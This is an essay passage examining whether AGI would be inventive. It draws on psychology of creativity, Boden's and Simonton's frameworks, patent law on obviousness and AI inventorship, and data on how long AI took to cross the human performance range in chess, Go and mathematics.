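Psychologists have also proposed smaller corrections. *Not Quite Equal Odds* reports that the relation between the quantity and quality of people's ideas depends on the personality trait of openness to experience. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* examines the "tilted funnel" hypothesis that prolific scientists differ more from each other in their number of successes than less prolific ones do. Overall, inventiveness depends partly on how much a person produces.

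### Ability, timing and luck

"The most inventive humans" could mean the people with the most inventive ability or those with the most impressive inventions. These may be different people, because an invention also depends on effort, teachers, timing and luck.

Multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same discovery, is a good test of how much timing matters. Isaac Newton developed calculus in the 1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz developed it independently in the 1670s. Charles Darwin had worked out natural selection by about 1838 but had not published it when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay with the same idea in 1858. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiple discoveries.

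These cases are strong evidence that no one person was indispensable. If Newton had died of plague in 1665, mathematicians would still have had calculus within about twenty years. But the cases don't show that the discoveries were easy or that any competent person could have made them. Suppose that only 20 people in the world can make a certain discovery, and that each has a 5% chance of making it in a given decade. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeds and a 26% chance that two or more do. So about 40% of such discoveries, when made, would have more than one discoverer, even though the ability is very rare and each person will probably fail.

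Repeated success is better evidence of a stable ability than a single success. Besides developing calculus, Newton transformed mechanics and optics, and Leibniz did important work in logic. This would be unlikely if they had only been in the right place at the right time.

Even so, the best-known inventors had a lot of help. *Analogy, Grossman, Intelligence* describes how Einstein had several of the physical ideas behind general relativity by the early 1910s, but lacked the mathematics to express them. His former classmate Marcel Grossmann pointed him to Riemannian geometry, which describes curved spaces. Richard Feynman was stuck on a new formulation of quantum mechanics until a colleague he happened to meet at a beer party told him about a paper by Paul Dirac. The essay suggests that AI might not have to reproduce Einstein, and that a system that reliably did what Grossmann did would already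 be very useful.

An AI trained on most of the scientific literature would not need to be told about a relevant paper at a party, as Feynman was, and its developers can run many copies of it for as long as they can pay for the computing. It might therefore match a great inventor's results with less of the ability that made that person exceptional. Anyone who defines AGI by the most inventive humans has to say whether the AI must match their ability or only their results.

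### How wide the human range is

Shockley's arithmetic does not show how much abler the best inventors are than everyone else. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the difference is tiny on the scale that matters for AI. He says people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the two humans almost in the same place. He reasons that the two humans have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while the chimpanzee's brain differs far more in design.

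Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with Yudkowsky and expects AI to go straight past the human range. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* quotes Bostrom's line that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." The diagram assumes that minds can be ranked on one line, an assumption that *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends as a harmless simplification.

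Brain sizes give this view some support. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, according to *Why so much variance in human intelligence*. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, which puts it roughly 12 standard deviations below the human average, and a mouse's is about 74 below. But the number of neurons correlates with IQ at only about 0.3 among humans, so most of the difference between people must come from something else.

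AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, replies to Yudkowsky that similar designs can perform very differently. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Breaking one random part can ruin a machine, and harmful mutations might do the same to a brain. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* concludes that a genius may be much harder to design than an idiot, even though their brains are very similar. This reply weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't show that he is wrong. AI Impacts accepts that large differences between people also reveal little about how fast AI will improve.

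A more direct approach is to measure how long AI took to cross the human range in particular tasks. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, pointed out that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players. AI Impacts later estimated when AI crossed the human range in several tasks.

| Task | Crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman, 1957–2006 | About 49 |
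| English draughts | Beginner to world champion, about 1956–1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman, before 1987 to 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to strong professional, 1998–2018 | About 21 |
| Diagnosing eye disease from images | Just below expert to expert, 1996–2016 | 10 or 20 |
| ImageNet, a test of classifying photographs | Untrained to trained human, 2012–2015 | 3 |

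Some of these dates are rough. The starting date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) comes from an unsourced diagram. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that programs had passed beginners by 1987. The end date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* is generous to the program Chinook, which took the title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) found a win against one strong professional, which does not establish superhuman play. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that the crossing took ten years, but the dates it gives are twenty years apart.

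The speed also depends on when the measurement begins. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion, after decades of mostly gradual progress.

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* makes the stronger objection that these figures measure competence rather than the ability to learn. Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so practice could explain most of the gap between him and a beginner. People might still differ little in their ability to learn. ImageNet fits this explanation. Nobody sorts photographs into a thousand categories for a living, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had to use one trained annotator as its best human, so the range that AI crossed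 in three years was already small.

Grace saw a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than game programs had. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points on the Elo rating scale each time their hardware doubled, and the human range is about 2,000 points. Doubling the size of a human brain would be a change of about seven standard deviations, which might raise intelligence by two standard deviations and chess skill by very roughly 300 points. If general AI improved that steeply with hardware, it might not take decades to cross the range.

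The most recent crossing in mathematics was much faster. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored only 4 out of 10 for mathematics on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues later devised, well below a well-educated adult. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 reached the level of American students who qualify for an invitational contest, about 1 in 600 of their age group, according to *What AI scores while we can still keep score*. In July 2026 models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores at the Olympiad, a result that only about one American student achieves every two years. The Riemann proof followed in November, although in July 2025 Litt had thought such a proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon.

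AI therefore took less than four years to go from below the level of an educated adult to proving a theorem that no one had been able to prove, compared with 49 years for chess. The essay converts the rarity of each contest result into a "Math IQ", which reaches 177 for a perfect score. This is misleading because only six students a year can be on the American team and most people never train for contests. The figure of four years also depends on counting from GPT-4. Programs were already proving textbook theorems in logic in 1956, and if the count starts with them, the same progress took seventy years.

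Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of an apparent village idiot to that of an apparent Einstein, though he added that the time taken was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He still thinks there is a vast range of possible intelligence above Einstein, and we can't test that by measuring how long AI takes to cross the human range.

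An AGI defined by the median person need not match the most inventive people. The same is true of one defined by the typical expert, since most people in Lotka's index wrote only one paper. But an AGI that can do everything any human can do must match them. The practical importance of this difference depends on the crossing time for inventiveness, which is how long AI takes to go from the median human level to the best. Nobody has measured it. If it is as short as it recently was in mathematics, an AGI at the median standard would match the best inventors within a few years. AGI could exist for decades before a machine invents a game as good as Go if the crossing takes as long as it did in chess.

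## What "inventive" means

To measure how long AI takes to cross the human range in inventiveness, researchers would first have to agree on what inventiveness is. Psychologists mostly study the broader notion of creativity. In 2012 Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out what their colleagues call the standard definition, which requires originality and effectiveness. Morris Stein had published a version of it in 1953. The definition excludes a random string of letters, which has no use, and the multiplication table, which is no longer original.

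The definition does not say how to combine the two qualities. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, multiplies them, because adding them would give high scores to a reinvented wheel, which works well but isn't original, and to an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is original but wouldn't fly. Multiplying gives both ideas zero, as does the weighted geometric mean that Kim and Runco use in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*.

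The standard definition also covers a lot of routine work. An engineer who designs a bridge for a new site by following the textbook produces something original and effective, but few people would call it an invention. Simonton therefore adds surprise as a third requirement. He takes it from the US Patent Office, which requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious.

In *Scientific Creativity*, Simonton turns the three requirements into a formula for the creativity, c, of a single idea:

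c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

Here p is the idea's initial probability, which is close to 1 if the idea comes to mind as soon as the person starts on the problem. The idea's final usefulness is u, and v is how much the person knew about that usefulness before having the idea. All three range from 0 to 1, so 1 − p measures originality and 1 − v measures surprise.

Simonton gives the example of a fairly unlikely idea (p = 0.2) that works quite well (u = 0.8) and began as a hunch (v = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. A perpetual motion machine may be at least as original (p = 0.1), and its inventor may have had no idea whether it would work (v = 0). But it cannot work (u = 0), so its creativity is 0.9 × 0 × 1 = 0.

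The value of v can greatly change the result. Suppose two people each have an unlikely idea (p = 0.05) that works well (u = 0.9). If one had almost no reason to expect success (v = 0.1), the formula gives 0.77. If the other already had good reason to expect it (v = 0.9), the formula gives 0.09. Simonton calls the second case irrational suppression, because something, such as a bias, must have kept the person from an idea they knew to be good.

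Simonton uses special relativity to argue that surprise is necessary. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink. Einstein derived the same equations from principles that made the ether unnecessary. Simonton treats the two explanations as equally new and useful, so only surprise puts Einstein ahead. This argument is not quite convincing because Einstein's principles were themselves new, so the standard definition could already favour him.

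A bigger problem with the formula is that it gives a lucky guess more credit than an equally good idea that the inventor had reason to believe in. Taken literally, it would give almost no credit to a superintelligence that could tell in advance which of its ideas would work, however much it discovered. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) suggest a way around this. They compare assessments of an idea's usefulness from before and after its consequences have played out, and treat the change as a measure of learning. If the assessments come from the field rather than the inventor, an AI can be sure of its idea and still surprise everyone else. The field's assessments are also better for comparing AI with human inventors, because nobody knows how to measure what an AI expected.

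### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The word "new" is ambiguous as well. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls P-creative (for "psychological"), from ideas that are new in history, which she calls H-creative. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

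The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced both kinds of novelty. He taught himself largely from one outdated book, and many of the formulas in his notebooks were rediscoveries of results that European mathematicians had known for decades. Others were new. The rediscoveries added nothing to mathematics, but they are almost as good evidence of his ability as the new results. Such evidence is much harder to get for a language model, because it was trained on most of what people have published and may just be reproducing the answer.

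Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches within a conceptual space, which is a style of thinking with its own rules, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. August Kekulé opened up a branch of chemistry by proposing that benzene is a ring.

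Most good work is exploration, though transformation has the most prestige. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) says that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces he had created in rare moments of transformation. Boden thought combination would be the hardest of the three for AI. A computer can easily put two ideas side by side, but it needs a huge store of knowledge about the world to tell which pairs are interesting. No system had one in 2009, but language models now do, so this particular reason no longer applies.

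No sharp line separates exploring a space from transforming it. Any change to the rules, however trivial, makes something previously impossible possible, so somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) adds that the answer depends on the starting point. If a scientist spends years learning to think differently and then makes a discovery, it counts as transformation relative to how they thought as a student, but only as exploration relative to how they thought the week before.

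### Operations on a conceptual space

Geraint Wiggins and Graeme Ritchie later expressed Boden's account in mathematics. In the version that Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, use, a creative system has four parts:

- a set of things that the system could represent
- a function N that rates how acceptable each thing is under the current rules
- a function V that rates how valuable each thing is
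- a strategy Q for moving from one thing to the next.

The conceptual space contains everything whose N is above some threshold. A system explores when it uses Q to search the space for new things that score highly on V. It transforms the space by changing N. Wiggins also counts a change in Q as transformation, because a better search strategy can reach things that the rules always allowed but the system could not find before.

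Whether move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was inside the space depends on N. If N accepts every legal move, all of them are inside the space and no Go move could be transformational. If N accepts only the moves that a strong human player would have considered in 2016, move 37 was outside the space. In the framework, such a move is an aberration, and a valuable aberration is a reason to change the rules. Professional players did later change their ideas about which moves are reasonable.

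Lahikainen and colleagues count a transformation as creative only if it gives the system access to things that score well on its existing V. This definition covers a better way of playing Go but not the invention of Go, which gave people a new thing to value. The framework is also hard to apply to real AI systems. Lahikainen and colleagues found eleven ways to match its parts to the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning agent, and the choice of match can affect which kinds of creativity the agent appears to have.

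In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) represent a scientific field as a network. Each point is an assumption or a rule, and arrows show which rules depend on which. Axioms are the points that depend on no others. A point's "transformative potential" is the number of other points that depend on it.

They prove that the point with the most potential is always an axiom. Suppose it were an ordinary rule, R. Then R would depend on something else, S. Everything that depends on R also depends on S, and so does R itself, so S has at least one more dependent than R. This contradicts the assumption that R has the most potential.

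Relativity is one of their examples. Newtonian physics assumes that time is the same for everyone, and its formula for momentum, mass times velocity, depends on that assumption. Einstein replaced the assumption, and the formula became

mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where m is mass, v is velocity and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, this is 25% more than Newton's value. General relativity went further and replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of spacetime.

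The theorem is about how disruptive a change is, not whether it is an improvement. Someone who falsely claims that gravity repels has changed something as basic as Einstein did. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that their model explains why a discovery had such wide effects but does not reconstruct how anyone made it.

They connect their model to the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished normal science, which solves puzzles within a paradigm, from revolutions, which replace the paradigm. In 2026, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier drew a similar distinction between exploiting paradigms and generating them.

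In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) turned Boden's three kinds of creativity into procedures that a language model can follow. They divide the conditions on a solution into requirements that must stay fixed and assumptions that the model may change. In the combinational procedure, the model finds a similar problem in a distant field, works out the mechanism that solves it, and applies that mechanism to the original problem. In the exploratory procedure, the model starts from a known solution and looks for neighbouring ones under the same assumptions. In the transformational procedure, it changes the assumptions and solves the problem again.

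The transformational procedure did best on two design tasks, controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge and reducing peak demand for electricity. The exploratory one did best at proposing scientific hypotheses, where it won 32.7% of pairwise comparisons, against 25.5% for the next-best method. These were small tests with fairly weak models. The creativity score for the design tasks was the average of novelty and usefulness, so a highly novel but useless design could get half marks.

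Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, explains these three terms geometrically. Suppose all the known data points lie along a line. Interpolation estimates values between the points, and extrapolation estimates values further along the line. Hyperpolation, Ord's term, estimates values off the line, in a dimension where there are no data. According to Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Hassabis had described a similar progression on a panel at MIT in 2023, with invention as the highest level. Ord links the lack of fundamental creativity in the AI systems of 2024 to their limited ability to hyperpolate, though people still dispute whether this limit will last.

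### The legal test

Patent offices decide every day whether something is inventive. In the United States, an invention must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and European law calls the same requirement an inventive step. The skilled person is a legal fiction, someone who knows everything published in the field but has no special talent. An examiner asks whether this person would have reached the invention from the published work without doing anything unusual.

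This is a much lower standard than matching the best inventors. The US office grants roughly 300,000 patents a year, and most of them cover small improvements. AI met this standard long ago. Boden mentions an AI program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s, and the chip received a patent.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that the standard may rise as AI improves. The skilled person has the tools that people in the field normally use. Once researchers routinely use AI that can invent, the skilled person must have it too, and anything the AI could easily find becomes obvious. If the AI eventually does the research alone, it becomes the skilled person. As it gets better, less will count as inventive, and eventually perhaps nothing will.

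Abbott's conclusion follows if courts count AI among the skilled person's tools, as they have done with earlier technology. They would then need a way to establish what a standard AI would have found, which is difficult because the same AI can give different answers on different days. The argument also shows that obviousness has to be judged as of a particular date. If skilled people already have the same AI, nothing it easily produces is inventive. A comparison between AI and human inventors therefore has to ask what would have been obvious to skilled people without the AI.

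Whether an AI can be named as the inventor is a separate legal question. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed patent applications in many countries for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. Abbott led Thaler's legal team. A US appeals court rejected the application in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court did the same in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether inventions are new or obvious. Singh, Sareen and Joshi report in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that, as of September 2026, the United States, the European Union and India all still require human inventors.

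The courts were interpreting the word "inventor" in patent statutes and did not rule on whether DABUS's designs were inventive. Current US guidance also concerns who counts as an inventor. In 2024 the patent office applied the rules for joint inventors to people who use AI. Each person had to make a significant contribution and do more than explain what the field already knew, as Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes. The office withdrew that approach in November 2025. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, whatever they contribute. The test is conception, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention in the inventor's mind, as quoted in Carlton Fields' *USPTO AI Inventorship Guidance Charts New Path Forward for AI-Assisted Inventions*.

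If no human conceived a design, an applicant therefore has no inventor to properly name, and the design could fail to get a US patent even if it surprised every expert. Under the US test of obviousness, by contrast, how an invention was made does not count against it, so a design that took one lucky afternoon is as patentable as one that took ten years.

### Solving problems and finding them

Solving a problem someone else has set is often routine, but it can be inventive, as move 37 was. Many scientists still think that finding the problem takes more inventiveness. Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution", and Hassabis says much the same. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complains that even the hardest AI benchmarks are the kind of exam he excelled at as a student.

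A family of programs called BACON, which researchers began developing in the 1970s, shows the difference. The programs rediscovered Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and several others from historical data. But their designers had programmed them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden thinks the greatest achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics could describe physical events, a question BACON was "spoon-fed".

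Some questions also need a new concept before anyone can ask them. Nobody could have asked how matter curves spacetime before physicists had the concept of spacetime. Kekulé needed the idea of a closed ring before he could ask which other molecules had one.

Someone also has to judge which results are worth keeping, an ability researchers often call taste. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims wrote a program that made random changes to the rules for drawing an image. It showed 12 images at a time, and a person chose which ones it would breed to make the next set. The program transformed its images easily, sometimes beyond recognition, but Sims could not write down what made one of them good. Ramanujan had excellent taste, yet he also needed the judgement of G. H. Hardy in Cambridge, who recognised from the strange formulas in his letter that this unknown clerk had to be a great mathematician.

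Having an inventive idea is also different from carrying it through. Alexander Graham Bell received his patent for the telephone on March 7, 1876, three days before his device first transmitted an intelligible sentence. The US Supreme Court upheld the patent in 1888, so legally he had invented the telephone before he had a working one. Ignaz Semmelweis discovered that doctors could prevent deadly infections after childbirth by washing their hands, but he failed to persuade his colleagues. As a result, his idea saved far fewer lives than it could have, but it was still just as inventive.

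An AI might be good at some of these activities and poor at others. People who disagree about whether AI can invent can therefore both be right, because the doubters often mean that it has not chosen its own problems, and the others often mean that it has solved very hard ones.

### Whether the product alone decides

All the definitions so far are based mainly on an idea's qualities, though Simonton's formula also includes what the idea's maker expected. Some philosophers and psychologists think this leaves out the most important requirement for a creative act, a creator who intends something and understands it. Runco himself updated the standard definition in 2023 to account for what he called the "artificial creativity" of AI.

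Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish functionalist creativity, which is observable in the product, from ontological creativity, which depends on the process and the person behind the product. They think AI agents already have the combinational and exploratory kinds of functionalist creativity. But they think agents lack ontological creativity, because agents have no interest of their own in a task, do not learn from experience after training, and have no intentions. They trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness.

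The product-only view has some strange consequences. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that nature makes shells and landscapes that people find new, surprising and valuable, although nobody designed them. Boden describes a stranger case, in which researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program to develop an oscillating circuit and instead got a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Neither the researchers nor the program had intended to make a radio, and it worked partly because someone had left a soldering iron plugged in.

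If only the product counts, that circuit was a small invention, even though it had no inventor. That sounds odd, but it is hard to see what else is wrong with it. The better objection to judging by products is that one good product might come from luck or copying. Repeated success on unfamiliar problems would answer that objection, as with Newton, whether or not the system was conscious.

Two of Franceschelli and Musolesi's gaps could matter even to someone who cares only about products. A system that cannot learn from its own work may fail at projects that take years, and a system with no interests may never look for problems it wasn't given. Engineers can test for both without settling whether the system has a mind. Boden considers whether computers can "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer. People can predict how AI will affect science without answering it,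 though they need an answer to decide who deserves credit.

### Five cases

The definitions give different verdicts on famous cases.

| Case | Original and effective? | Simonton's formula | Boden's kind | Obvious to skilled people at the time? | Intention and understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | Anything from low to high | Exploratory by the rules of Go, transformational by human style | No | Disputed |
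| Ramanujan's formulas | Yes, except the rediscoveries | High if he was guessing, lower if he knew | Mostly exploratory | No | Yes, though he often gave no proof |
| The telephone | Yes | Middling, since Bell had reason to expect success | Combinational, with one changed assumption | No, though a rival had a similar idea | Yes |
| General relativity | Yes | Middling to high | Transformational | No | Yes |
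| The game of Go | Yes | Impossible to estimate | Probably transformational | Unknown | Unknown |

All five cases meet the standard definition, apart from Ramanujan's rediscoveries, so the definition is little help in deciding whether AlphaGo did the same sort of thing as Einstein.

Simonton's formula is least stable on move 37, where the score depends on what counts as prior knowledge. AlphaGo's network for predicting human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so p is close to zero. Suppose u is 0.9, because the move helped win the game. If v covers only the information AlphaGo had about this move before it began its search, v might be 0.1, and the creativity score would be 0.81. But AlphaGo had also learned from millions of games how to estimate its chances of winning from any position. If that counts as prior knowledge, v might be 0.9, and the score would fall to 0.09.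 Ramanujan's intuition raises the same difficulty. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis describes intuition as knowledge that the brain has acquired through experience and cannot put into words. If he is right, Ramanujan knew more in advance than he could explain, and his best formulas were less surprising to him than to Hardy.

The telephone ranks lower on Boden's scale of prestige than on most people's lists of great inventions. Bell had studied how the eardrum moves the small bones behind it, and he combined that mechanism with the telegraph. He also changed one assumption, replacing the telegraph's on-off pulses with a current that varied continuously like the voice. Elisha Gray filed a notice describing a similar device on the same day that Bell filed his patent application. The coincidence doesn't prove that the idea was obvious, but it suggests that the telephone was within reach of the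 best engineers of 1876.

The telephone is also the only one of the five that a European patent office could accept today, because the law excludes scientific theories, mathematical methods and rules for playing games as such. General relativity is excluded as a scientific theory, however surprising it was. Obviousness is therefore a more useful test for judging AI than patentability.

Go, Hassabis's example of true invention, is the hardest case. It is more than 2,000 years old, and nobody knows who invented it. Its inventor may have had a flash of insight, or generations of players may have adjusted the rules of an older game until it became good. If Go developed gradually, each change might have been obvious to the people who made it, and no single person did what Hassabis asks of an AI.

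## Whether general ability brings inventiveness

Whether one person invented Go or many generations did, they used human minds to do it. The main argument that an AGI would be inventive starts from that fact:

1. People invent by means of cognitive processes, such as remembering, reasoning and judging.
2. An AGI matches people on all cognitive processes.
3. Therefore an AGI can invent as people do.

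The main argument against it starts from how language models learn:

1. A language model learns the patterns in existing human work.
2. A system that has learned only those patterns can recombine familiar ideas or explore a conceptual space, but it cannot transform one.
3. The greatest inventions transform a conceptual space.
4. Therefore a language model cannot make the greatest inventions.

The two conclusions are compatible. If both arguments were sound, a language model could never become an AGI that matches people at everything.

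### Whether inventing takes more than thinking

Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, without running any experiments. Other discoveries needed observation as well as thought. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had got into one of his dishes and that the bacteria near it had died, which led to penicillin. An AI that received only the written results might have taken the dish for a spoiled sample.

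Laboratories matter most in fields where ideas can't be tested quickly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as fields that often lack cheap and clear ways to evaluate a proposal. An AGI would have to wait for experiments in these fields, as human scientists do. The need for laboratories therefore limits an AGI's speed of invention more than its ability to invent.

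Motives are a harder case. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite research by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who found that people are more creative when a task interests them for its own sake, and note that AI agents work only on what someone gives them. Interest keeps people working and also leads them to problems that nobody assigned. Developers can replace the persistence by letting an agent run for longer. They can also reward a system for trying kinds of solutions it has rarely tried, which Franceschelli and Musolesi consider an approximate, synthetic version of curiosity. Someone who cares only about inventions can accept a synthetic version if it leads to good problems, but it is not yet clear how often it does.

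Inventors also depend on communities, as Einstein depended on Grossmann. A model trained on the scientific literature already has much of what a community provides and can ask people for the rest, but it still needs others to take up its work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI on unsolved mathematical problems, notes that the effect of AI solutions on mathematics will depend on human experts understanding them. The effect of Ramanujan's formulas also depended on experts understanding them.

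The premise that people invent by thinking is roughly right, as long as the AGI gets the same outside help that human inventors get. The premise that an AGI matches people on all cognitive processes is much weaker. Most definitions of AGI are about tasks, and a system can do a task without using the process a person would. The premise also doesn't specify which people. If it means the median person, the conclusion implies very little invention, and if it means the best person at everything, the definition already includes inventing.

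A more useful version of the argument leaves inventing out of the definition and claims that inventing consists entirely of abilities the definition includes. This is plausible, since nobody has found a separate faculty of invention in the brain. But to invent, a system would need all of those abilities at once. Shockley's account multiplies the abilities together, so someone who is 50% better than average at each of eight abilities is about 25 times as productive as average. If the eighth ability is at a tenth of the average, the person is only 1.7 times as productive (1.5<sup>7</sup> × 0.1 ≈ 1.7). An AI with superb reasoning but almost no long-term memory could have the same problem. The argument is therefore good evidence about a system only if the system has no serious gaps, however high its average ability.

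### From Lovelace to the "Einstein AI model"

Ada Lovelace made an early version of the opposing argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but it could not anticipate any mathematical truth. Lovelace thought people could get unexpected results by making up arbitrary mathematical laws and setting the engine to work on them, but she expected this to be little more than a "philosophical amusement". The engine had no way to pick out the results that mattered, an ability that later systems added.

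Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace could judge only from the machines of her time. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any such machine can originate something, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine can too. Turing also answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be sure their own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

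He also reported that machines often surprised him. People think this is impossible, he argued, because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. That assumption is false, since the axioms of mathematics were well known long before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. But surprise is a low standard, because a random number generator meets it too. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

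Turing also compared the mind to a nuclear reactor. In a small reactor, each incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea given to them produces on average less than one new idea, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. If each idea leads on average to r more, and r is below 1, a single idea produces 1/(1 − r) ideas in total, including the original. That is 2 ideas when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99. When r is above 1, the total has no limit. If minds work like this, a small improvement in an AI system could greatly increase its output of ideas, so one model's poor record would be weak evidence about the next.

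Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, with the experimenter's judgement taking the place of natural selection. Modern developers do something similar, which makes Lovelace's wording out of date. They train a model and find out what it can do, without knowing how to order it to prove a theorem step by step.

The modern version of the objection is about what such training rewards. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf wrote that AI companies were on course to build "a country of yes-men on servers". He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected AI to compress a century of scientific progress into five to ten years. Wolf had done well in exams but was shocked to find, as a PhD student, that he was a mediocre researcher. He concluded that Einstein was not a scaled-up good student, and that a breakthrough requires someone to doubt what the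 textbooks agree on, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. He thought language models were instead filling in the gaps between things people already knew. In June 2025 he told Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, that current systems were unlikely to make the discoveries some laboratories hoped for.

Wolf expected AI to find at least one remarkably elegant proof soon, and he said in advance that this would not count as a paradigm shift, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute him. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that these proofs include results on ten open problems, which OpenAI released in August with Lean certificates. Wolf also limited his claim to current trends and to models that had not been given an incentive to question what they know, so a change in training could resolve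 his objection.

One of Wolf's examples doesn't fit his argument very well. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won a Nobel Prize for turning CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, into a tool for editing genes. Wolf presents this as a paradigm shift, but it could equally be a brilliant application of a known mechanism to a different problem. In Boden's terms that is combination, which even sceptics think language models can do.

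Franceschelli and Musolesi go further than Wolf and explain why they think AI agents cannot reach transformational creativity. An agent chooses each action by predicting what is likely to come next, so it stays within the pattern of human language it has learned. They think letting the agent write its own software tools doesn't help, because the same model writes the tools. They accept that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, but they classify this as extrapolation, because the model found a pattern in simpler expressions and generalised it. They would be more impressed by a new kind of geometry or a new programming paradigm.

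They make two concessions that weaken this argument. They say an agent cannot break with existing understanding unless fine-tuning has pushed it away from the human pattern, and most leading models are heavily fine-tuned. They also say testing for transformational creativity may be impossible. If so, it is hard to see how they can be confident that agents lack it.

### What reinforcement learning changes

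A language model learns the patterns in human work during the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It discovered many of the standard human openings, then came to prefer others. So a learning system can go beyond human work, at least where it has a perfect grader.

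Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can strengthen only what the model sometimes does already. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem and makes 1,000 attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of earning a reward. Developers can get round this by starting with easier problems, but somebody has to find a series of problems that leads to the hard one.

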